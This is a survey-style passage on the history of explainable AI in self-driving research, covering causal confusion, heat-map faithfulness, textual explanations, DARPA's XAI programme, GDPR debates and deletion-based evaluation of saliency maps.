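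The proposed remedy has two stages. First, the developers train one network to work with any subset of its n inputs. A list G of ones and zeros switches each input on or off, and the network receives both the remaining inputs and G, with a new random G for each training example. The network can then follow 2ⁿ possible driving policies, one for each subset. Second, the developers intervene to find the right subset. They can ask an expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree, or run the policies and record the total reward. A simple regression then estimates how much each input helps or harms, so they don't have to try all 2ⁿ subsets.

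When candidates acted for themselves, the method performed almost as well as the unconfused network on the hill and hopping tasks after a few dozen attempts. It matched that network in two of the three games, once the comparison network used the same compressed version of the screen. Asking the expert did not work in the games. Letting candidates drive a real car in order to choose between them would be dangerous, so the method needs a good simulator. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested it only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed the narrower problem of networks that copy the previous action, with a method that needed only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues changed the starting conditions instead, but they tested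 this on balancing a pole and moving a robot arm, not on driving.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in networks that drove in CARLA, a simulator with traffic, pedestrians and traffic lights. The networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". A car standing at a red light in one frame is nearly always still standing in the next, so the training data linked low speed with no acceleration. Some networks learned this link, stopped at a light and never started moving again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

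They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of trips that failed in this way increased with the amount of data. More hours added more examples of the same misleading pattern. In most conditions, training on only 10 hours gave the best results.

As a partial remedy, they made the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, to encourage it to use visible cues such as traffic lights and free road. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

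### What a heat map could have revealed

Heat maps are good at finding faults like the network's reliance on the dashboard light. Like the source tag in the horse photographs, the light is small, separate from the relevant objects, and should not influence the network's output. An engineer who saw it highlighted could cover the light and see the braking stop.

Kim and Canny's filter, however, would keep the light in the map and label it a cause. That label would be correct by their definition, in which a region is "causal" if it affects the network's output. De Haan and colleagues instead ask whether the feature affected the human driver's action. Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only what affects the network. To tell whether the light affected the driver, a person has to look at the map and know that drivers don't brake because of a dashboard light.

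The inertia problem would be harder to find. The current speed enters the network as a separate number, so a map of the image cannot show its influence. The map might even be bright over the traffic light while the speed kept the car stationary. Attribution methods could reveal the influence of speed, but only if researchers included it among the inputs being analysed. The choice of data can also hide the problem. Kim and Canny, for example, left out all frames in which the car was moving at less than one metre per second.

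Traces of past actions may be the worst case because they need not look suspicious. A network that receives several frames can infer the driver's recent steering from the movement of the lane markings and repeat it. Its heat map would be bright over the lane markings, where an engineer hopes to see it. The fault shows up in how the network drives, so tests in a simulator or on the road are necessary even when the heat maps look right.

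A later survey, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021), discusses the limits of saliency maps and describes how Mohseni and colleagues (2019) predicted PilotNet's failures from its heat maps. This is useful for a warning system, and it can work even if the maps are not faithful, as long as they look different when the network is about to fail. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) notes in its discussion of Kim and Canny's method that a heat map may not satisfy the developers of a steering system.

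## 2015 to 2020: driving models that state reasons, take advice or show intermediate steps

From 2015, several groups built driving models that output sentences, or quantities such as the distance to the car in front, as well as driving commands. An engineer who wants to know why a network braked too late needs that distance. A heat map can highlight the car but doesn't estimate how far away it is.

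### Thirteen numbers

Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a convolutional network to turn each camera image into 13 affordance indicators, which are quantities that bear directly on what the car can do next. One is the angle between the car and the road, seven are distances to lane markings, and five are distances to the cars ahead. A short hand-written program then drives by these numbers. Its steering rule is

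steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width)

where C depends on driving conditions. If the car is 0.4 metres off-centre on an 8-metre road, the second term is 0.05. If the car already points back towards the centre at 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the two terms cancel and the wheels stay straight. Another formula lowers the speed as the car ahead gets closer.

The program receives only these 13 numbers from the image, so anyone can recompute its commands from them. After a collision, an engineer can check whether the network overestimated the distance or the program reacted badly to a correct estimate. The engineer still can't tell how the network estimated the distance. The list also covers only lanes and cars, so none of the numbers represents a pedestrian who steps into the road.

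Chen and colleagues trained the network on 484,815 images from 12 hours of human driving in TORCS, a racing game. On test tracks, its distance estimates were off by an average of about 0.16 metres for the markings of the car's own lane and 4.7 metres for the car ahead, and they report that it drove without collisions. An end-to-end network easily followed an empty road, but one trained for traffic often hit the car in front, even on its training track. Chen and colleagues blame contradictory examples. Behind a slow car, one driver follows, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right, so nearly identical images are paired with different steering. That explanation is plausible, but the end-to-end network for traffic also had about a sixth as many training images and lacked the hand-written rules for changing lanes.

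### Boxes and a cost map

The neural motion planner, first presented in 2019, learns the planning step too. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, feed laser scans and a detailed map into one network with two output branches. One branch draws boxes around other vehicles and forecasts where they will be over the next three seconds. The other produces a cost volume, a stack of maps that give the cost of being at each position at each future moment. The planner samples many paths that the car could physically follow and picks the cheapest:

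s* = arg min Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the car's position at time t and cₜ the cost map for that time. Suppose that waiting behind a bus costs 1, 2 and 2 at three successive moments, and overtaking it costs 1, 1 and 9. The totals are 5 and 11, so the car waits, and an engineer can see that the third moment ruled out overtaking.

Nobody can label the correct cost of every position. Training therefore pushes the cost of the human driver's path below that of randomly sampled paths, by a margin that grows with their distance from the human path and with any traffic violation. The planner's competitors on recorded city driving were an end-to-end imitation network, a planner with hand-written costs and a rule that follows the lane and the car ahead. These are the results after three seconds:

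| | Distance from human path | Collisions | Crossed a solid yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 1.92 m | 1.72% | 5.38% |
| Hand-written costs | 2.99 m | 2.21% | 5.02% |
| Lane-following rule | 2.80 m | 2.39% | 0.64% |
| Neural motion planner | 2.35 m | 0.78% | 2.99% |

The imitation network stayed closer to the human path but had more than twice as many collisions. A collision here means that a planned path overlaps another vehicle's position. Those positions were recorded, so the other drivers could not react to the planned path.

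The planner never uses the boxes, which come from a separate branch, so they aren't its reasons, even though they look like them. A box around a van, for example, doesn't show that the cost map took the van into account. Training the network to draw boxes didn't make the planner less safe, but most of the reduction in collisions came from the penalty for traffic violations. Without that penalty, training with boxes changed the collision rate only from 1.42% to 1.40%, though it reduced line crossings from 3.85% to 3.26%. Adding the penalty then cut the collision rate to 0.78%.

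The planner in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) bases its decisions on maps that people can read. These maps forecast which areas each kind of road user will occupy. They pass more information to the planner than a bounding-box detector would, because they keep irregular shapes and low-confidence objects, while the detector discards any object that scores below its threshold.

### Reasons from imaginary driving instructors

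Cost maps are useful to engineers, but passengers are more likely to want an explanation in words. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X) to train a model to write such explanations. The dataset has 6,984 dashboard-camera videos, totaling 77 hours. Online workers who knew US driving rules annotated the videos as if they were driving instructors. They marked the start and end of over 26,000 actions, and separately described what the driver was doing ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping").

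Two workers annotated some of the same videos. In 165 clips where both described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 200.7 against each other on CIDEr, the text-overlap score. A reason from a different video with the same action scored 136.7. The reasons therefore depend on the video, but much of a typical reason can be guessed from the action, much as a VQA model can guess answers from the question.

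The system has two parts. The controller uses an attention map and a recurrent network to predict acceleration and change of course from the latest four frames and the car's motion. After training it, Kim and colleagues froze it and trained an explanation generator, which receives the controller's predictions and image features and writes the "what" and the "why". They compared three ways of choosing the image features:

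- With strong alignment, the generator uses the controller's own attention map.
- With weak alignment, it computes its own map, and training penalises differences from the controller's.
- Without alignment, it computes its own map freely. Kim and colleagues call the resulting sentences rationalisations and those of the aligned versions introspective.

The penalty for weak alignment is

λ Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

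where αᵢ is the controller's attention weight on region i, βᵢ is the generator's, and λ sets the strength. If the controller's weights on three regions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the generator's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sum is 1.17. If the two maps are identical, it is 0.

For the human ratings, three judges assessed each sentence for 250 clips, and a sentence counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it:

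| Alignment | CIDEr, reasons | Correct reasons | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Weak alignment gave correct reasons for only five more clips out of 250 than no alignment, a difference that could easily be chance. The differences in CIDEr are not due to alignment alone, because the two aligned versions in the table also used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on a few regions, and the unaligned one did not. Without that extra training, strong alignment scored 62.2 and weak alignment 64.2, so alignment alone added at most about two points.

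Concentrating the attention also made driving predictions worse. The controller's average error in acceleration rose 17%, from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared, and reached 5.02 at the most extreme setting. This is one of the few driving studies to measure directly how much accuracy a model loses when it is made easier to read.

Alignment could matter more in individual clips. In one clip, the controller's attention map covered a vehicle ahead, and the aligned generators produced sentences saying that the car in front was moving slowly. The unaligned generator's map missed that vehicle, and its sentence said that the car was turning right. But an aligned sentence is only as faithful as the controller's attention map, and Kim and Canny had already used a causal filter to show that more than half of the regions highlighted in such maps may have no effect on steering. Kim and colleagues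 left applying that filter to future work.

### From explanation to advice

The next step was to let people talk to the car. Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, had found that imitation networks pay too little attention to pedestrians, because stop lights and junctions predict a driver's behaviour better. They collected 5,675 clips with two kinds of advice: what to do ("stop at an intersection") and what to watch ("there is a pedestrian crossing"). A recurrent network turns the advice into a list of numbers, u, and the controller multiplies the features x of each image region by it, number by number:

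z = x ⊙ u

Suppose a region has the features 2 and 3, the first of which responds to people and the second to lane markings. Advice about pedestrians might give u = (1.5, 0.5), which changes the features to 3 and 1.5. Pedestrians then count for more in the rest of the computation. These are the median errors against the human driver's speed and steering angle:

| Advice | Speed | Steering |
|---|---|---|
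| None | 3.98 km/h | 3.92° |
| What to do | 4.25 km/h | 3.53° |
| What to watch | 3.28 km/h | 3.78° |

Kim and colleagues write that all the models given advice did better, but advice on what to do increased the speed error. In the test, instructions such as "Stop at an intersection" also gave away part of the answer, because the researchers had made them from descriptions by workers who had watched what the driver did.

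In a fairer comparison, the networks received no advice during testing. A network trained with advice on what to watch, and with a penalty that kept its attention similar with and without the advice, had a speed error of 3.36 km/h. This was still clearly below the 3.98 km/h of the network that had never received advice, although its steering was no better. In VQA, training with irrelevant image regions had helped about as much as training with the right ones. Kim and colleagues reported no control with irrelevant advice, so the gain may not come from looking at the right things.

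A year later, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, moved the advice into training, in the form of rules such as "if the road is wet, slow down". A wet road passes through their model as follows:

1. A vision network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and the attention map spreads its weights over whole objects.
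2. An observation generator writes "the road is wet".
3. Another network converts this sentence into a command, "slow down".
4. The controller combines the command with the image features and outputs a speed and six positions for the car over the next three seconds. At 10 metres per second these would lie 5 metres apart, and at 6 metres per second only 3 metres apart.

This system produces the sentence before the driving command, unlike the 2018 system, where the sentence came afterwards and could not affect the command. The rules are less general than they sound, because they are the "why" and "what" sentences that workers had written for BDD-X.

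A comparison model that received only simple commands, such as turning or merging, had a median position error of 1.35 metres on recorded driving. Adding the rules reduced the error to 0.81 metres, and adding the object-based vision network reduced it to 0.65. Without the car's current speed as an input, the rules reduced the error only from 2.28 to 2.14 metres. The generated sentences also came closer to the human ones, with a CIDEr score of 98.2 for reasons, compared with 69.5 in 2018.

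Tests in the CARLA simulator gave better evidence that the sentences affected the driving. The car failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. The failure rate fell when Kim and colleagues supplied the observation "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", so the controller was using the sentences. However, it also receives the image features directly and might brake for something that the sentence leaves out.

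### Reasons from a fixed list

Free-text explanations are hard to grade, so *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues) replaced them with 21 fixed reasons, such as "traffic light is green" and "solid line on the left". Its dataset, BDD-OIA, has 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Workers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip, and why.

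The network detects objects, selects the ten that seem most relevant to driving, combines them with features of the whole scene, and outputs actions and reasons together. Its training error is

L = L(actions) + λ L(reasons)

so with λ = 0 it ignores the reasons. The table gives F1 scores:

| | Forward | Stop or slow | Left | Right | All actions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only (λ = 0) | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.675 | – |
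| Actions and reasons (λ = 1) | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| Reasons only | – | – | – | – | – | 0.418 |

Learning the reasons improved predictions of every action, with the largest gains for left turns and lane changes. Xu and colleagues point out that the left and right actions had fewer examples, so the extra information helped more there. VQA-E had shown a similar but smaller gain for models that learned to explain their answers.

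Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that people's reasons are useful training data. This is narrower than their conclusion that explainable systems can outperform uninterpretable ones, because the two networks they compare have the same design and are equally opaque inside. The difference is that one learned from 21 more labels per image. The experiment does not show what happens to accuracy when a network has to reach its decisions through readable steps.

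The actions don't depend on the reasons either. The same layers compute both, so the network can output "stop" and give a green light as the reason. Its reasons were also often wrong, with an F1 score of 0.422, or 0.208 when rare reasons count as much as common ones.

### Whose reasons?

The sentences and labels in BDD-X and BDD-OIA come from people who watched recordings but did not drive the car or have access to any model. In 2018, Kim and colleagues conceded that their annotations were post hoc rationalisations, and that nobody can collect a human account of what a controller computed. They defended the annotations by arguing that the visible scene usually contains the typical cause of a driver's action, such as a sign that explains a turn.

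That defence works for red lights but much less well for causes the camera can't record. If a driver slows down to look for a house number, a worker who has to write something may write "because of the traffic ahead". BDD-OIA partly avoids this problem because its workers judged which actions were possible rather than why the driver chose one, and anyone can check against the picture whether an obstacle blocks the left lane.

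The objection seems as decisive here as it was for written explanations in VQA, but it counts only against treating the sentences as reports of the model's computation. The sentences could still be used to train a better driver, since an instructor can give good advice without knowing how the pupil thinks.

Some of the labels are also missing or appear to be wrong. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing annotations from BDD-OIA, which left 7,946 training images, compared with 16,082 in the original experiments. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. One possible cause is that workers annotated five-second clips, but Xu and colleagues trained on only the last frame, by which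 time the car may have passed the light.

### Language models as drivers and annotators

Researchers kept extending these datasets as vision-language models arrived. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes BDD-3AA, which adds outlines of the objects that an explanation mentions. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* used OpenAI's GPT-4V to write richer descriptions for BDD-OIA, with prompts about road conditions, pedestrians and nearby moving objects. The new text is more detailed, but it still comes from an observer of the recording, and GPT-4V receives only the last frame.

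Once models could write a fluent reason for any driving decision, it became more important to test whether their answers depended on the images at all. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench to test this. It has 20,498 question-answer pairs and 19,200 frames, and covers perception, prediction, planning and explanation. Its 17 settings include clean images, corrupted images and questions with no image.

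According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), DriveBench showed that vision-language models often produce plausible answers without proper grounding in the image. Part of the problem is that some test questions have skewed answers. In one set of multiple-choice questions about a car's behaviour, from the dataset DriveLM-nuScenes, the right answer is "Going Straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a program that always gives that answer can get that score without using the image. This is the same language prior found in early VQA, but in a more dangerous setting.

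Researchers often have a GPT model grade open-ended answers, and DriveBench found that these grades can be distorted when the grader lacks clear context or a scoring guide. A well-written reason for braking could then earn a good grade even if the model that wrote it had received no image of the street.

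## 2015 to 2021: the money, the law and the research communities

Heat maps, written explanations and readable driving models appeared within a few years of one another, often from the same people. DARPA funded many of those people through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme. Schwalbe and Finzel report that the abbreviation became popular among researchers after DARPA wrote about the programme, though it was already more than ten years old.

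### A label from an army game

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) used the term "Explainable AI (XAI)" for one feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to lead about 120 soldiers. For example, if the player ordered a platoon to clear a building, the program split the order into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then into floors and rooms, until each soldier had a place to go.

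By then the player might no longer see how the order had led to a soldier's movements. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would blame the program for failures caused by their own orders. So in the review after each mission, players could replay the action, click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the platoon was doing.

The game's designers named MYCIN as one of their models. People had written the game's tasks, as they had MYCIN's rules, and had given each task a name and conditions for starting it. DARPA applied the label "explainable AI" to a harder problem, because a trained network contains no list of named tasks.

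### The programme's design

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. The programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 developer teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, though actual spending may have differed.

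Each team had to combine a machine learning group with a group in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Their explanations were meant for end users who depend on a system's decisions, such as intelligence analysts, not for the engineers who build it. These users should be able to tell why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, and when to trust it.

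In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three strategies for making AI explainable. "Deep explanation" meant changing a neural network so that it learned more explainable features, or training a second network to write explanations. "Interpretable models" meant using models that were interpretable by design, and "model induction" meant fitting a surrogate model, as LIME does. All three drew on existing research. DARPA illustrated the reason for pursuing them with a chart of accuracy against explainability.

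A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It reviewed existing theories, developed a model of how explanations affect users and advised the other teams on how to test their systems.

The developers worked in one or both of two challenge areas:

- In data analytics, a system picks out items of interest from large collections of images, video and text. An analyst uses its explanations to decide which items to pursue and which are false alarms.
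- In autonomy, a system learns to carry out missions, for example with a simulated drone. It explains its behaviour in a review afterwards, much as in the army game, and an operator decides which tasks to give it next.

Gunning asked for explanations of high-level decisions in the second area and excluded low-level motor control. An explanation of why a car gave way to a bus would fit that request better than a heat map for a steering angle.

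### What the evaluations would measure

The US Naval Research Laboratory was the programme's independent evaluator. Gunning and Aha list four experimental conditions. In three, people would use the same system with full, partial or no explanations. In the fourth, they would use a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first three shows the effect of the explanations, and the fourth helps to show whether making a system explainable reduces its accuracy.

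The evaluators planned to measure how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, how well they did their own task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. In the 2016 plan, letting users correct the system's errors counted as "extra credit".

The plan covered simulatability, the ability to predict the system's behaviour, so it addressed readability as well as accuracy. But it had no separate test of faithfulness. Gunning and Aha held that an explanation's effectiveness must be judged by how it helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that an explanation can help people without being faithful.

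Comparing the teams was also difficult. If they used different test problems, one team's better result might only mean that its problem was easier. In 2016 Gunning planned to let the teams choose their own problems for the first phase and then move everyone to common ones. Gunning's 2017 *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* kept this plan, with VQA, CLEVR and a driving simulator among the candidates. By 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the second-phase problems.

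### The same people on three tasks

Nine of the eleven teams worked on recognising things in images or video, on VQA or on driving, and only Berkeley's worked on all three. The table is based on Gunning and Aha's descriptions:

| Team leader | Images and video | VQA | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Activity recognition (ACT-X) | VQA-X | BDD-X videos, CARLA simulator |
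| Raytheon BBN | Names for hidden units | Photographs, then video | – |
| SRI International | Visual evidence for answers | Photographs and films | – |
| Rutgers University | Explanation by example | Yes | – |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Scenes from networks of cameras | – | Driving in a game engine |
| Charles River Analytics | Pedestrian detection | – | – |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Activity recognition in video | – | – |
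| Texas A&M University | ImageNet photographs | – | – |
| Carnegie Mellon University | – | – | Simulated vehicles |

The Berkeley team shows how methods spread from one task to the next. Gunning lists Trevor Darrell as its leader and Zeynep Akata and John Canny among its members. Darrell and Akata had co-written the 2016 paper that generated sentences about birds, and then *Multimodal Explanations*, which did the same for VQA. Canny had worked with Jinkyu Kim on attention maps for steering. In 2018 all four helped write *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, which joined a controller like Kim and Canny's to a sentence generator.

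They carried over a weakness as well, because in both tasks the people who wrote the training sentences had not seen the model.

Raytheon BBN's team included Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, who had helped create the VQA dataset, the human attention maps and Grad-CAM. It also included Antonio Torralba, a co-author of the paper on class activation maps, which Grad-CAM generalised. Song-Chun Zhu, who led the Los Angeles team, later co-wrote *Attention cannot be an Explanation*.

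Much of this work was under way before the programme began in May 2017. Grad-CAM and the bird sentences both date from 2016. DARPA brought the inventors of these methods into one programme and required them to test explanations on users. In his 2017 update, Gunning illustrated deep explanation with a sentence about a downy woodpecker, one of the species in the bird paper.

### What the managers reported in 2021

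In 2021 Gunning, Matt Turek and two colleagues published a retrospective on the programme. Clancey lists it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* beside the psychology team's papers. Turek, who had taken over as manager, also presented results that year. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, he counted about 12,700 participants in the user studies, about 10,800 of whom had worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's online job platform. Most of the evidence therefore probably came from members of the public rather than the analysts and operators for whom DARPA wanted explanations.

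Turek's most general positive finding was that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were also more helpful when the system was wrong, and especially so for unusual cases. But they improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also noted that measurements could change over time, so a result from a single short session may not last.

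He gave several examples from individual teams, including Berkeley's Guided Zoom. This program compares the evidence for a classifier's new prediction with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can then change the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Explanation methods can therefore improve a model, but the program makes the comparison itself, so nobody has to understand the explanation.

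In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw a chest scan with examples chosen to show how an algorithm recognised a collapsed lung. They predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. That is useful to someone checking the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the examples helped anyone diagnose patients.

On driving, Turek cited Kim and colleagues' work and said that taking advice from users improved safety and raised trust well beyond what explanations achieved alone. The safety evidence described in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles* came from a simulator. Higher trust is also an ambiguous result, because DARPA wanted appropriate trust, and a passenger who trusts a car more than its driving deserves is worse off than one who doubts it.

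### A right to explanation?

DARPA's programme was only one cause of the field's growth. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) say that explainability research re-emerged in 2016 because deep learning researchers needed tools to explain their networks, companies needed explanations for safety-critical systems, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Gradient maps and deconvnets were already in use by then, but 2016 is about when explanation became a public issue.

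The GDPR became law in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would in effect create a "right to explanation", allowing people to ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them, such as rejecting their loan application.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation created no right to an explanation of an individual automated decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, a part of the preamble that helps courts to interpret the law but creates no duty by itself. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and her colleagues took this to mean a general account of how a system works, which a company could give before it made any decision. They also pointed out that the relevant rules cover only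 decisions that involve no human and have legal or similarly serious effects.

The dispute was about whether the law requires global or local explanations. The wording of the law supported the reply more strongly, but the claim of a right to explanation spread anyway, and Mueller and colleagues repeated it without qualification in 2019. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice moved the law closer to Goodman and Flaxman's view. It held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit check, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

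Beaudouin and colleagues also expected impact assessments to become mandatory for high-risk AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 introduced wider duties for such systems, including a requirement that users be able to interpret their output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The GDPR protects people whose personal data a system uses, so it has little to do with explaining why a car braked or why a network classified a picture as a bus. Technical standards are more relevant to driving. Schwalbe and Finzel cite ISO 26262, a road vehicle safety standard that requires access to the components of safety-critical software. They also cite a 2020 draft, ISO/TR 4804, that explicitly requires machine learning components to be explainable.

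Explanation methods also address only some of the reasons people can't challenge an algorithm. Mueller and colleagues summarise four problems that the computer scientist Ed Felten identified: an algorithm may be secret, too complex to follow, unreasonable or unjust. A surrogate or heat map helps mainly with complexity. Outsiders may have nothing to explain if a company keeps its model secret, and an accurate explanation doesn't correct an unjust decision.

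### Who studied what

By 2021 the literature on explainable AI was so large that researchers were reviewing its surveys. Schwalbe and Finzel covered more than 50 of them, and an earlier study they cite covered 53. The psychology team's review grew by nearly 200 references between its February 2018 and February 2019 editions. These figures show the field's growth but do not break it down by discipline.

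The disciplines mostly worked on different parts of the problem. Computer vision researchers developed class activation maps and methods for generating sentences about images, while machine learning researchers worked on general methods such as LIME and SHAP. Specialists in human-computer interaction designed the displays people use to explore explanations. Psychologists and philosophers studied what people accept as an explanation and what they learn from it. Beaudouin and colleagues observe that the vocabulary also differed, with data scientists preferring "interpretability" and most policy documents using "explainability".

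The social sciences had results that developers could have used. Mueller and colleagues cite experiments showing that what counts as a good explanation depends on the learner's goals. They also apply the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which listeners expect a speaker to leave out what the listeners already know. If a car tells an experienced driver "I am stopping because the light is red," the driver may wonder what other obvious things it will explain.

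Beaudouin and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The person supervising the car needs to know at once that it hasn't recognised the cyclist. An engineer investigating later needs a detailed record of the car's decisions, which would only have distracted the supervisor.

### Explanations built for their builders

*Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, a 2017 paper by Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg, argued that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. Its title came from a book about software that suits programmers better than customers. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg wrote that machine learning experts are poorly placed to judge what makes sense to other people, and that the field was not using decades of research on how people explain things to each other. As evidence, they examined the reading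 list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found that few of its papers drew on the social sciences.

The charge fits much of the work from these years, although a workshop reading list is a small sample and the organisers had chosen it for their own purposes. Researchers designed gradient maps and class activation maps around what they could compute, and usually judged the resulting pictures themselves. Few papers tested explanations on people.

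One defence of explanations that only engineers understand is that some are meant for the people who build the system. Bojarski and colleagues developed VisualBackProp to help engineers debug a steering network, so its display did not need to make sense to anyone else. Turek also listed developers as one of three audiences for explanations, along with end users and regulators. This defence does not apply to methods that researchers present as a way to earn the public's trust.

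DARPA's programme is a partial answer to the charge, since Gunning had asked for a psychology team in 2016, before it was made. But that team's review supports part of the charge. Mueller and colleagues urged AI researchers to report their experiments as psychologists do, describing the participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether an explanation helped or the task was easy.

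Miller became a collaborator. Clancey's list includes publications from 2018 to 2023 that Miller wrote with members of the psychology team. In 2019 Miller also published a long review of social science research on explanation. Its best-known finding is that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a car braked instead of changing lanes. Most heat maps can't answer such questions, because they show the evidence for one output without comparing it with an alternative.

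## 2017 to 2020: tests of whether heat maps reflect the model

People can find a heat map helpful even if it misdescribes the network, so researchers also needed tests that didn't depend on users. Such tests are hard to design because the correct map is unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which pixels mattered to a network would have no need to estimate it. Judging a map by eye is a poor substitute. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a map that covers every stroke of a handwritten 3. The map looks sensible, but it doesn't show that the missing strokes on the left are what separate a 3 from an 8.

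Researchers therefore tested maps indirectly. They altered the picture or the network and checked whether the map and the output changed as they should.

### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

If a map ranks pixels correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly. Bach and colleagues had tested LRP this way on handwritten digits, by switching pixels between black and white, which gave the test the name pixel flipping. Pixels in a colour photograph have no opposite value, so Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. They scored each map by the average drop:

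AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k = 0 to L

where f(x₀) is the class score for the original picture, f(xₖ) is the score after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. They made 100 replacements, which covered 15.7% of each picture, and averaged the results over 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. LRP had the highest scores on all three, with deconvnet second. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than a random order.

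Several of these researchers had invented LRP, so the comparison was not independent, though they used networks that other people had trained. They also acknowledged that a gradient measures something slightly different from what this test measures. A low score may even be due to the classifier, since AOPC rose with accuracy when they measured it at several stages of one network's training.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two similar scores in *RISE*. For the deletion score, a program sets pixels to zero in order of importance and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. Suppose two maps for the same bus photograph give these probabilities of "bus":

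| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

With straight lines between the points, and the two end points counted at half their value, the area for map A is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) = 0.25. The area for map B is 0.45, so map A ranked the important pixels higher.

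For the insertion score, the program instead starts from a blurred copy, restores the most important pixels first, and again measures the area, but this time a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because the classifier might label an oval patch restored on a plain background as a balloon.

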